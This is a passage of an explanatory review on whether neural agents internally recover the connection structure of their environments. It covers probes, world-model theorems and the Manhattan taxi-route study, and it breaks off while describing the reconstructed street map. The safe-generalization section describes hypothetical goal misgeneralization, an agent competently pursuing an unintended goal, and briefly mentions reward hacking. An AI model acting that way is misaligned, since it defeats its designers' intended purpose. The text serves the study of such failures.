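# Do Learned Agents Recover the Topology of Their Environment, and Does It Predict Safe Generalization?

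## What it means for an agent to hold a map and to generalize safely

Researchers can often reconstruct parts of an environment from the internal activity of neural networks that learn to act in it or to predict sequences it produces. They have recovered positions in a maze, the pieces on a game board and sometimes the links between places from networks that were never given a map. The topology of an environment is its pattern of connections: which situations lead to which, where the loops are, and which moves have no way back. Researchers are investigating whether networks that behave well have recovered this topology, and whether recovering it makes them behave safely in conditions unlike those they trained in.

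The idea of an internal map comes from the study of animals. After watching rats learn mazes, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s that an animal carries a "cognitive map" of its surroundings. Neuroscientists later found cells in the rat brain that fire at particular locations. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, reviews that work and uses "map" abstractly to mean a correspondence between neural activity and the world that allows operations on the activity to support inferences about the world, such as the shortest path from A to B. Such a map need not resemble a paper one or be complete. Jeffery concludes that the mammalian map is a mosaic of fragments, some of which preserve distances better than others.

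### Agents, rewards and sequence models

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action, which may change the environment's state. It chooses according to its policy, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over the next action. A reward is a number that scores how well a step serves the task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward. The environment is described by transition probabilities, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The training objective depends only on reward, so if a map forms, it forms because it helps the agent earn reward or as a by-product.

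A sequence model learns from recorded sequences. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a finite alphabet, and returns a probability distribution over the next token. The tokens can be words, moves in a board game or turns at street corners. A language model starts out as a sequence model trained on text, and an agent built on one has usually been trained with reinforcement learning as well.

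Zhu points out that people use the term "world model" for many different things in this literature. Here it means a representation of how the environment's states follow from one another. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out careful criteria for the term in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, but they require only a representation of the world's current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet their criteria by representing where it is, even if it had no information about where any move leads.

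### The state graph and a corridor with a pit

The state graph describes precisely how the environment is connected. It has a point for every state and an arrow from $s$ to a different state $s'$ whenever some action $a$ has $P(s' \mid s, a) > 0$. The definition discards the size of the probabilities, so a slip that happens once in a hundred tries gets the same arrow as a certain step. This suits questions about what can happen rather than what usually happens. The definition also leaves out the reward, so the graph is the same whatever the designers want the agent to do. Learned models tend to give every outcome at least a small probability, so for them researchers replace zero with a small threshold.

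Topology is determined by the arrows alone, so doubling the length of every passage in a building changes the distances but not the topology. The London Underground map shows which stations connect but distorts how far apart they are. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, contrast topological maps, which encode links between states, with geometric maps, which also encode the distance and angle between them. A geometric map supports shortcuts across open ground that the traveller has never crossed, while a topological map is better suited to cluttered spaces, where a wall may block the straight line to the goal. The two can coexist. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, people finding their way through unfamiliar grids mostly steered by direction and switched to known links near landmarks and goals, and networks trained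 by reinforcement learning did much the same. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, argue that people exploring a new place learn a "labeled graph", a network of connections with local distances attached, because walkers in their study usually took the shortest of several routes that a purely topological map would have treated as equal.

The later arguments use a small example, a ring-shaped corridor of six cells numbered 1 to 6. An agent can walk from each cell to either neighbour, which gives 12 arrows. The inner wall has a gap at cell 4, and an inward step there drops the agent into a pit, which adds a thirteenth arrow. At every other cell, the wall blocks an inward step and the agent stays where it is. No action leads out of the pit, so no arrow leaves it.

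Suppose a researcher decodes a map from an agent's internal activity and finds all 13 true arrows, plus one that runs from the pit back up to cell 4. Recall, the share of true arrows that the map contains, is 13/13. Precision, the share of the map's arrows that are true, is 13/14, or 93%. Both scores are excellent by the usual standards, but the map's one error represents the only irreversible move in the environment as reversible.

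Compare a map whose only fault is that it lacks the arrow from cell 1 to cell 2. An agent relying on it would take five steps round the ring where one would do, and would come to no harm. There are 42 ordered pairs of distinct states in the corridor, and for each pair one can ask whether the agent can get from one state to the other by any route:

| Decoded map | Recall | Precision | F1 (harmonic mean of the two) | Pairs with a wrong answer |
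|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true arrows, plus a false one out of the pit | 13/13 | 13/14 | 0.963 | 6 of 42 |
| All true arrows except the one from cell 1 to cell 2 | 12/13 | 12/12 | 0.960 | 0 of 42 |

The dangerous map has the slightly better combined score, even though all six of its wrong answers concern escape from the pit. An average over arrows weights them all equally, but the arrows that matter most for safety may be very few.

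### Three standards of evidence for an internal map

Being able to read the environment's states from a network's activity is the weakest evidence that the network holds a map. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the environment from that activity. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activity, $W$ and $b$ are the weights that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, here one of the seven states. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, $h$ usually comes from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the sum of the initial encoding of the input and everything that the layers up to $\ell$ have written into it. Information from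 an early layer can therefore remain in the stream for many layers, whether or not anything later uses it.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, partly because information can pass from a network's input into its activity without any learning. A network with random weights transforms its input but rarely destroys the information in it, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a linear readout of the internal features of a network trained on routes through Manhattan predicted the latitude and longitude of street intersections with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.988. The same readout on an untrained copy of the architecture still explained about half of the variance, with an R² of 0.534 for latitude and 0.474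 for longitude.

The probe can also do the learning itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. They called the difference selectivity. In the corridor, if the seven states produce linearly independent patterns of activity, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the states, including a random one. It would then name the cell with perfect accuracy but have a selectivity of zero.

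To rule out trivial successes, Li and colleagues count a world model as "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot read it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if such a probe cannot read it from the output. If the corridor agent receives its cell number as an observation, finding that number inside the network does not show that the agent learned a map. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's low accuracy may mean only that the probe was too simple for the form in which the network stores the information.

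A probe can read the current state from a network that holds no map. If the network gave the corridor's seven states seven unrelated patterns, a probe could name the current cell every time, but nothing in the network would indicate that cell 3 borders cell 4. A stronger standard is that relations between the internal patterns preserve relations between the states. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this a structural correspondence and cautions that such correspondences are easy to construct. A researcher could pair any seven distinct patterns with the seven states and get a perfect correspondence just by defining two patterns as "related" whenever an arrow joins their states. To count as evidence, the internal relation has to be one that the researcher fixed beforehand and that the network could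 plausibly exploit, such as closeness between patterns or the step from one pattern to the next when the agent moves. Even then, the match may be a coincidence, or it may come from another structure that resembles the environment. For example, the patterns might mirror the order in which the agent visited the cells during training, which on a ring looks much like the layout.

The strongest of the three standards is that the network uses the map. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, use an analogy to explain why the weaker evidence is not enough. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A network differs from the pond if it uses the decodable information, which researchers can test by editing its internal activity and observing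 what happens to its behaviour.

Common interventions include ablation, activation patching and steering. Ablation removes part of a network's activity. If a probe reads some property along the direction $w$, the edit $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} w$ deletes the part of the activity $h$ along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model processes "The capital of Germany is" while one of its components carries the activity it had for the same sentence about France. If the model then answers "Paris", that component holds information that the answer depends on. Steering pushes the activity along a chosen direction. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on product reviews in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the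 network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones.

In the corridor, an experimenter could wait until the agent is in cell 1, replace its internal pattern for cell 1 with its pattern for cell 5, and check whether it moves as it would from cell 5. If it does, the network uses its record of position. Showing that it also uses the connections between cells requires a further test, such as erasing its internal record of the connection from cell 1 to cell 2 and checking whether the agent takes the longer route.

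Barez and colleagues list ways that interventions can mislead. An ablation can leave behaviour unchanged even if the network uses the removed information, because the network may hold a second copy. An edit that does change behaviour may also have altered something other than its target. Still, a successful and specific intervention is much better evidence than a probe alone.

Millière and Buckner also report a requirement from the philosophy of representation that bears on safety, which is that a system must be able to misrepresent whatever it represents. A corridor agent can misrepresent its environment in two ways. Its map may be wrong, as with the false arrow out of the pit, or its map may be right but the network may be wrong about its current state, an error in localization. For example, an agent in cell 4 with the internal pattern for cell 3 may step inward, because that step is harmless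 from cell 3. An observer who saw only the fall could not tell which error caused it.

### How researchers score a map

Map fidelity is how closely the internal map matches the true state graph, and its value depends on the measure used. Probe accuracy is the share of cases in which a probe names the right state, so it doesn't measure whether the map has the right connections. Connections recovered is the share of true arrows that appear in the decoded map, ideally reported with precision. Distance similarity is how well the distances between the network's patterns agree with the number of steps between the corresponding states in the graph. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) applies a related measure, kernel alignment, to transformers trained by reinforcement learning, and tracks how the match with the true layout changes with the network's experience of a new environment.

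Distance similarity cannot capture one-way moves, because the distance between two patterns is the same in both directions. An agent can move from cell 4 to the pit in one step but can never return, and no arrangement of points in ordinary space can express that difference. A researcher who scores a network by the geometry of its patterns will usually make the graph symmetric first, which erases the difference between the true corridor and the one with the false return arrow. Some reinforcement learning methods derive coordinates for states from the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections, and the standard version also assumes that every connection runs both ways. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a version for graphs with one-way moves and relates the error of such representations to how well connected the environment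 is.

### The three parts of safe generalization

Conditions are off-distribution if the agent rarely or never encountered them in training. An agent generalizes safely if, in such conditions, it stays competent, keeps to the intended goal and acts cautiously. It can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the corridor agent always started in cell 1 during training, and a coin, the only source of reward, was always in cell 3.

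Competence is the ability to get something done at all. If a door is shut between cells 1 and 2, which never happened in training, a competent agent turns round and reaches cell 3 through cells 6, 5 and 4, while an agent that has only learned to take two steps clockwise walks into the door. Competence here is directly linked to the internal map, because a map that includes the loop contains the detour.

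An agent can have an accurate map and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the door is open again and the coin is now in cell 5. The designers wanted an agent that fetches coins, but in training, fetching the coin and going to cell 3 earned exactly the same reward, so the agent may have learned either goal. If it goes to cell 3 and stays there, it has shown goal misgeneralization, which means that it competently pursues an unintended goal outside the training distribution. Because the state graph contains no information about which state the designers prefer, a perfect map would not have prevented this, and a better map might even get the agent to the wrong cell more reliably.

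In an unfamiliar situation, caution means avoiding moves that cannot be undone, or stopping, delaying or asking for help. If the coin is at the bottom of the pit, a cautious agent stays on the ring or signals for help, even though the coin is in plain view. An agent's behavior here depends on both its map and its dispositions. An agent that avoids irreversible moves but has the false return arrow in its map will step into the pit, because the map shows a way back. An agent with a flawless map will also step in if nothing in its training discouraged getting stuck. An agent that halts whenever its observations look strange would be cautious even without a map.

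### Three views

Researchers disagree about what the findings of internal maps show. One view, based on mathematical theorems, is that an agent competent at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned how its environment is connected. Vafa and colleagues argue that networks can succeed without a coherent map. For example, a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes picks legal turns almost every time, but the street plan implied by its outputs is badly wrong. Beckmann and colleagues, who examined the internals of one of those taxi models, argue that having a map and using it are separate abilities, so a network with a faithful map can still get lost.

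## The view that capable agents must learn how their environment is connected

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which shows that some optimal regulator of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state. People usually summarize it as the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the proof establishes much less, since the function could be as trivial as doing the same thing in every state. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

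Since 2024, researchers have proved sharper theorems supporting the view that capable agents must learn a model of their environment. The theorem most relevant to topology is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Those probabilities determine the state graph.

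### Competence at many goals

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay constant over time. The agent sees the current state and can reach every state from every other. It receives a goal instead of a reward, so researchers call it goal-conditioned.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot does well if it picks the alternative more likely to succeed and carries it out.

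The theorem measures competence by a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. It concludes that the policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

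$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find out that number by observing only the robot's choices. The experimenter has the robot press either a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds when the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence the count after pressing a button, so a competent robot presses the button for the likelier result.

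| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The experimenter raises $k$ step by step and records only which button the robot would press. An optimal robot switches from red to green at $k = 7$, and dividing 7 by the 10 attempts gives the estimate 0.7. A suboptimal robot with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome yields all the transition probabilities.

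The error bound limits how far an imperfect agent's switching point can be from $mP$, the mean number of openings in $m$ attempts. The standard deviation of that number is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, to show that the switching point lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of $mP$. Dividing this distance by $m$ bounds the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds one more. The depth is therefore $n = 2m + 1$, and substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ gives the bound above.

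If an action's result is certain, $P$ is 0 or 1 and the error is zero. One attempt is then enough, because one of the two buttons leads to certain failure and any agent with $\delta$ below 1 must avoid it. So in an environment without chance, an agent that is even slightly competent at goals of depth 3 has a policy that determines the state graph exactly. This is the theorem's best support for the view that capable agents recover topology.

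### Rare transitions and short horizons

The guarantee is weaker when transitions are random. For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth up to $n = 51$, $(n-1)(1-\delta) = 45$. If a transition has $P = 0.5$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45} \approx 0.105$, which is small enough for the estimate to be usable. For a hazard with $P = 0.01$, such as a step on which the robot slips once in a hundred tries, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.0198/45} \approx 0.021$. This is about twice the probability of the hazard, so an estimate of zero satisfies the bound.

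Depth 51 allows 25 attempts, and the chance of no slips in all 25 is $0.99^{25}$, or 78%. A competent agent therefore bets on no slips, just as it would if slipping were impossible, so the extracted graph has no arrow for the slip. To force an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ to bet on at least one slip, the experimenter would need goals of depth 151, which allow 75 attempts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only learn sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

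They also prove that agents with the shortest horizon need no model. If the next state alone determines whether each goal is met, an optimal agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal, and its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. In the proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

### The experiment

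Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the extraction algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents at each training length. All of them violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely on some goals. Extraction still worked fairly well for the best-trained agents. The mean extraction error for these agents fell from 0.066 at goal depth 10 to 0.031 at goal depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155.

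A table filled with zeros provides a baseline for these figures. Richens and colleagues say they average the error over all 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. The table's average error would be 0.05, because the 20 outcome probabilities for each action in a given state add up to one. At depth 600, the extracted models had a lower error than the table only for agents with at least 4,000 steps of experience.

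The experiment is also limited because every agent in it built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, but it recovered the models behind those choices, including their mistakes. This would explain why deeper goals barely helped with the least-trained agents. The experiment shows that extraction can work when an agent has a model, but it doesn't test whether an agent would develop a model if it were trained without one.

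### Adaptation to changed conditions

The 2025 theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment. Safe generalization is mostly about environments that change, which the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt addresses more directly. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

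The environment then shifts through a "local intervention", which changes one or more variables by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, or through a random mixture of such interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of this type, the optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. The method resembles the one with the buttons. The experimenter varies the proportions of a mixture to find the point at which the best decision changes. If the agent has a small regret, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts.

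Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To judge each patient's risk well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

This theorem has demanding assumptions of its own:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, not only the likely ones.
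- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This strengthens the conclusion, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. "Almost all" then leaves out a few finely balanced tasks, such as those in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.
- The decision must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. Classifying a patient qualifies, but walking through a building does not.

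The restriction on decisions matters most for topology because the agent in these tasks doesn't move from state to state, so it has no state graph to learn. The recovered arrows connect a disease to a symptom, for example, rather than one room to the next. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to agents that act on their surroundings, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025.

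Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge than achieving new goals, as Richens and colleagues point out. Suppose each state has two parts that change at the same moment, one causing the other. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but an agent can't tell from them which part is the cause. It could therefore be optimal for every goal in its training environment and still be unprepared for an intervention on one of the parts.

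### Randomized agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. Randomizing agents must have $\delta$ below 1/2, because a robot that tossed a fair coin to choose a button would achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. With $m$ attempts, the error is at most

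$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the earlier example, with 25 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.19 when $P = 0.5$ and about 0.087 when $P = 0.01$. The error bound for the rare hazard is now almost nine times the hazard's probability.

In the extension to hidden states, the agent sees only observations, which may be the same in every state, but the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes shows that the agent only needs to pick the right button and can move at random after that first choice, because the goals have no deadline and random movement will eventually bring it back to the door as often as necessary. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that it fails if the goals refer to observations, and that it might fail if delay were penalized. The agent in this theorem must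 have information about how states are connected, but it never needs to know which state it is in.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that agents must keep track of hidden states, assuming only that they do well on average when betting on what they would observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose two rooms look identical, and the door at the end leads outside with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the rooms must place the same bet in both, so it wins half the time on average. An agent that remembered which room it was in would win 90% of the time. An agent that does nearly that well on such pairs must therefore have different memory states for the two rooms.

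### Is the assumed competence realistic?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption that one failure rate holds across all goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, they prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and acts only on the current state and the goal, then for any fixed failure rate, there is a goal at some depth on which the agent does worse. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance. But it weakens Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, because the agents that Lu and colleagues consider eventually exceed any fixed failure rate as goals get longer.

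Lu and colleagues propose certifying transitions one at a time. They test the agent on goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, and show that an agent that does well on them must have an accurate estimate of that transition. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops when asked to write on the paper. This agent also planned with an explicit model, so this experiment has the same limit as the earlier one.

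The assumption is also demanding because the goals are unusual. The robot at the sticky door is in effect answering a question about probability, and it is not very surprising that an agent that answers thousands of such questions well has information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets of tasks would probably work too. Cifuentes reduces the requirement further, to goals with just two branches, such as the door opening on all $r$ attempts or staying shut on all $s$ attempts. Neither result covers an agent trained for a single purpose, such as fetching a coin, and most of the agents that researchers have examined for internal maps are of that kind.

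### Pits and other points of no return

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes disconnected regions and pits like the one in the ring-shaped corridor. Richens and colleagues need this assumption because the agent must return to the same state for each new attempt, which it cannot do after falling into a pit. Cifuentes makes the same assumption, as do Lu and colleagues. These theorems therefore offer no guarantee about environments with irreversible moves, which are the moves that most require caution.

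Nayebi also relies on the assumption for environments that the agent fully observes, but not in the results on hidden states, where the agent only has to predict what would follow a given sequence of actions. It can therefore bet on whether it would still be in the pit ten steps after stepping in. To do well on such bets, it would have to predict correctly that there is no way out. However, the evaluation has to include those bets, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Averaging also hides rare failures. If one bet in a thousand concerned the pit, getting all of those bets wrong would add at most 0.001 to the agent's average regret.

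### Extractable is not the same as internally represented

An agent could satisfy the 2025 theorem without containing anything that looks like a map. For example, it could use a giant table that lists the right first action for every either-or goal. The experimenter could calculate every transition probability from the table, but none of them would have its own entry, because the information would be spread over thousands of answers. Zhu observes that even an ordinary policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world, and the theorem's agents contain one in this sense.

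Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, and they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. The conference version of their paper had a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which could suggest that the agent relies on the model. They also argue that a capable agent's internal activity must encode the model, because that activity determines its choices. But this argument applies to the agent's activity across all the goals together. While the agent pursues one goal, its activity has to determine only what it does next. The theorem doesn't imply that a probe would find the model in the activity for a single goal, or that connected states would have similar patterns of activity.

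Nayebi comes closer to a claim about internal states, since the agent's memory must differ wherever the right bets clearly differ. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same bets and make no unnecessary distinctions, their memory states are the same up to a relabelling. But the relabelling can be arbitrary, so seven unrelated patterns for the corridor's seven states would satisfy the result as well as seven patterns arranged in the shape of the corridor.

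An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices would then be too poor for the extraction algorithm to recover the model, though Richens and colleagues note that a probe might still find it.

### Extraction as a safety tool

Several proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. Richens and colleagues worry that agents trained without explicit models will become capable in domains that people cannot model themselves. Their theorem suggests that people could instead extract a model from the agent, without access to its internals. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. They expect problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, to become important in these long tasks.

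The method is far from practical for large environments. The maze with 625 states and five actions has almost two million combinations of state, action and outcome, and each takes several queries. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work. Whoever runs the extraction also needs independent evidence that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent falls short of the required standard, there is always a false model of the environment under which its behaviour would have met that standard. Their certificates require reliable outside knowledge of the transition being certified, so they present the method as an audit limited to what someone can check in a trusted test environment.

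Extraction also assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which infers the environment from an agent's behaviour and a known goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a known environment. If the robot at the sticky door simply preferred green buttons, it would press green for every value of $k$, and the experimenter would conclude that the door never opens.

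## The view that networks succeed without a coherent map

Rodney Brooks based his case against internal representations on his experience building robots. *Intelligence without representation* (1991) describes machines made of layers that link sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third steered it towards distant places it detected with sonar. The robot needed no map because it could always sense its surroundings again.

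Today's sceptics mostly study networks that cannot do that. A transformer that predicts a taxi's turns receives only the start, the destination and the turns so far. But it can use this whole sequence as another substitute for a map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up any earlier part of a sequence, so ordinary training does not force it to compress the past into a record of its current state. It may instead learn shortcuts that work on familiar sequences and fail on others.

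### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known evidence for this view is the taxi study by Vafa and colleagues. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They trained transformers only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence consisted of a start, a destination, the directions of a route between them and an end marker.

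The researchers created three sets of routes. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed on 50 copies of the street network with random delays that imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks, in which the taxi turns at random and the destination is wherever it ends up.

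All the resulting models appeared to have learned the city's layout. Given places that were not paired in the training data, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

### Why next-move accuracy is a weak test

The usual test of such a model is how often its top-ranked next move is legal. All three taxi models almost always ranked a legal move first. A random compass direction would be legal only about 27% of the time, so the models had learned something about the streets.

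Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole environment if it predicts exactly the right set of legal next moves after every possible sequence of moves. However, a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

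The usual check is weaker still, because it covers only the top-ranked move. A model can rank a legal turn first and still give substantial probability to a street that doesn't exist.

A better test has to look further ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, implies that for any two distinct states in a minimal description of an environment, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Even the shortest such sequence may be long, and a test that checks only shorter ones can't distinguish the two states.

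### The compression and distinction tests

Consider a town with five junctions:

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | east to B, south to C |
| B | south to D |
| C | east to D |
| D | east to E |
| E | west to D |

Two routes lead from A to D, "east, south" and "south, east". A taxi at D has the same options whichever way it came, so a model should accept the same continuations after both routes. The compression test checks whether it does. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Suppose a model gives "east" 99.8% after the first route, but 92% after the second, with the other 8% on "west". Its top-ranked move is correct both times, so its next-move accuracy is perfect. But it fails the compression test because it accepts "west" only after the second route.

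The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. East is the only legal move from both C and D, so a one-step test cannot separate them. A two-step test can, because "east, east" is legal from C but not from D. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary as the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but illegal from another. The boundary for C against D contains only "east, east".

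Let $B$ be the true boundary and $S$ the set of all continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. Let $\hat{B}$ and $\hat{S}$ be the same sets according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{S}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap S|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

Suppose a model accepts "east, east" and "east, north" after "south", which leads to C, but only "east, west" after "south, east", which leads to D. "East, east" is the one true difference between C and D, so the model's recall is 1. "East, north" is a false difference, because no street runs north from D, so its precision is 1/2. A model that treated C and D as the same place would accept the same continuations after both routes, and its recall would be 0.

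In the Manhattan version, a state is an intersection together with a destination, because the end marker is legal only on arrival. This makes about 21 million states, so the researchers sampled them. The table gives their results, along with the accuracy of a linear probe that reads the current intersection:

| Training routes | Legal top move | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
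|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest paths do badly on everything except the older measures. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treats the same state differently depending on how the taxi got there. Variety in the training routes seems to matter more than network size. The noisy-path and random-walk models both have 1.5 billion parameters, but the noisy-path model scores much like the 89-million-parameter model trained on exact shortest paths.

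The compression score of 0.50 comes from a very strict test. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked them after the other, and a single disagreement gave the pair a score of zero. If a continuation had 40 turns and disagreements were independent, a disagreement rate of 0.06% per turn would make a model fail half the pairs. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raises the random-walk model's compression precision to 0.79, while its distinction precision and recall stay at 1.00 and 0.97. Lowering it to one in a million raises compression precision to 0.99, but the model then accepts so many illegal moves that its distinction recall falls to 0.11. No threshold produces good scores for the models trained on shortest paths.

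### The reconstructed street map

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the models' routes imply. They generated 6,400 rides from each model and gave them to an algorithm that built the map from real streets wherever it could. When a ride made an illegal turn, the algorithm added the false street that kept the rest of the ride legal for longest. It allowed at most four exits per intersection and no street longer than half a mile.

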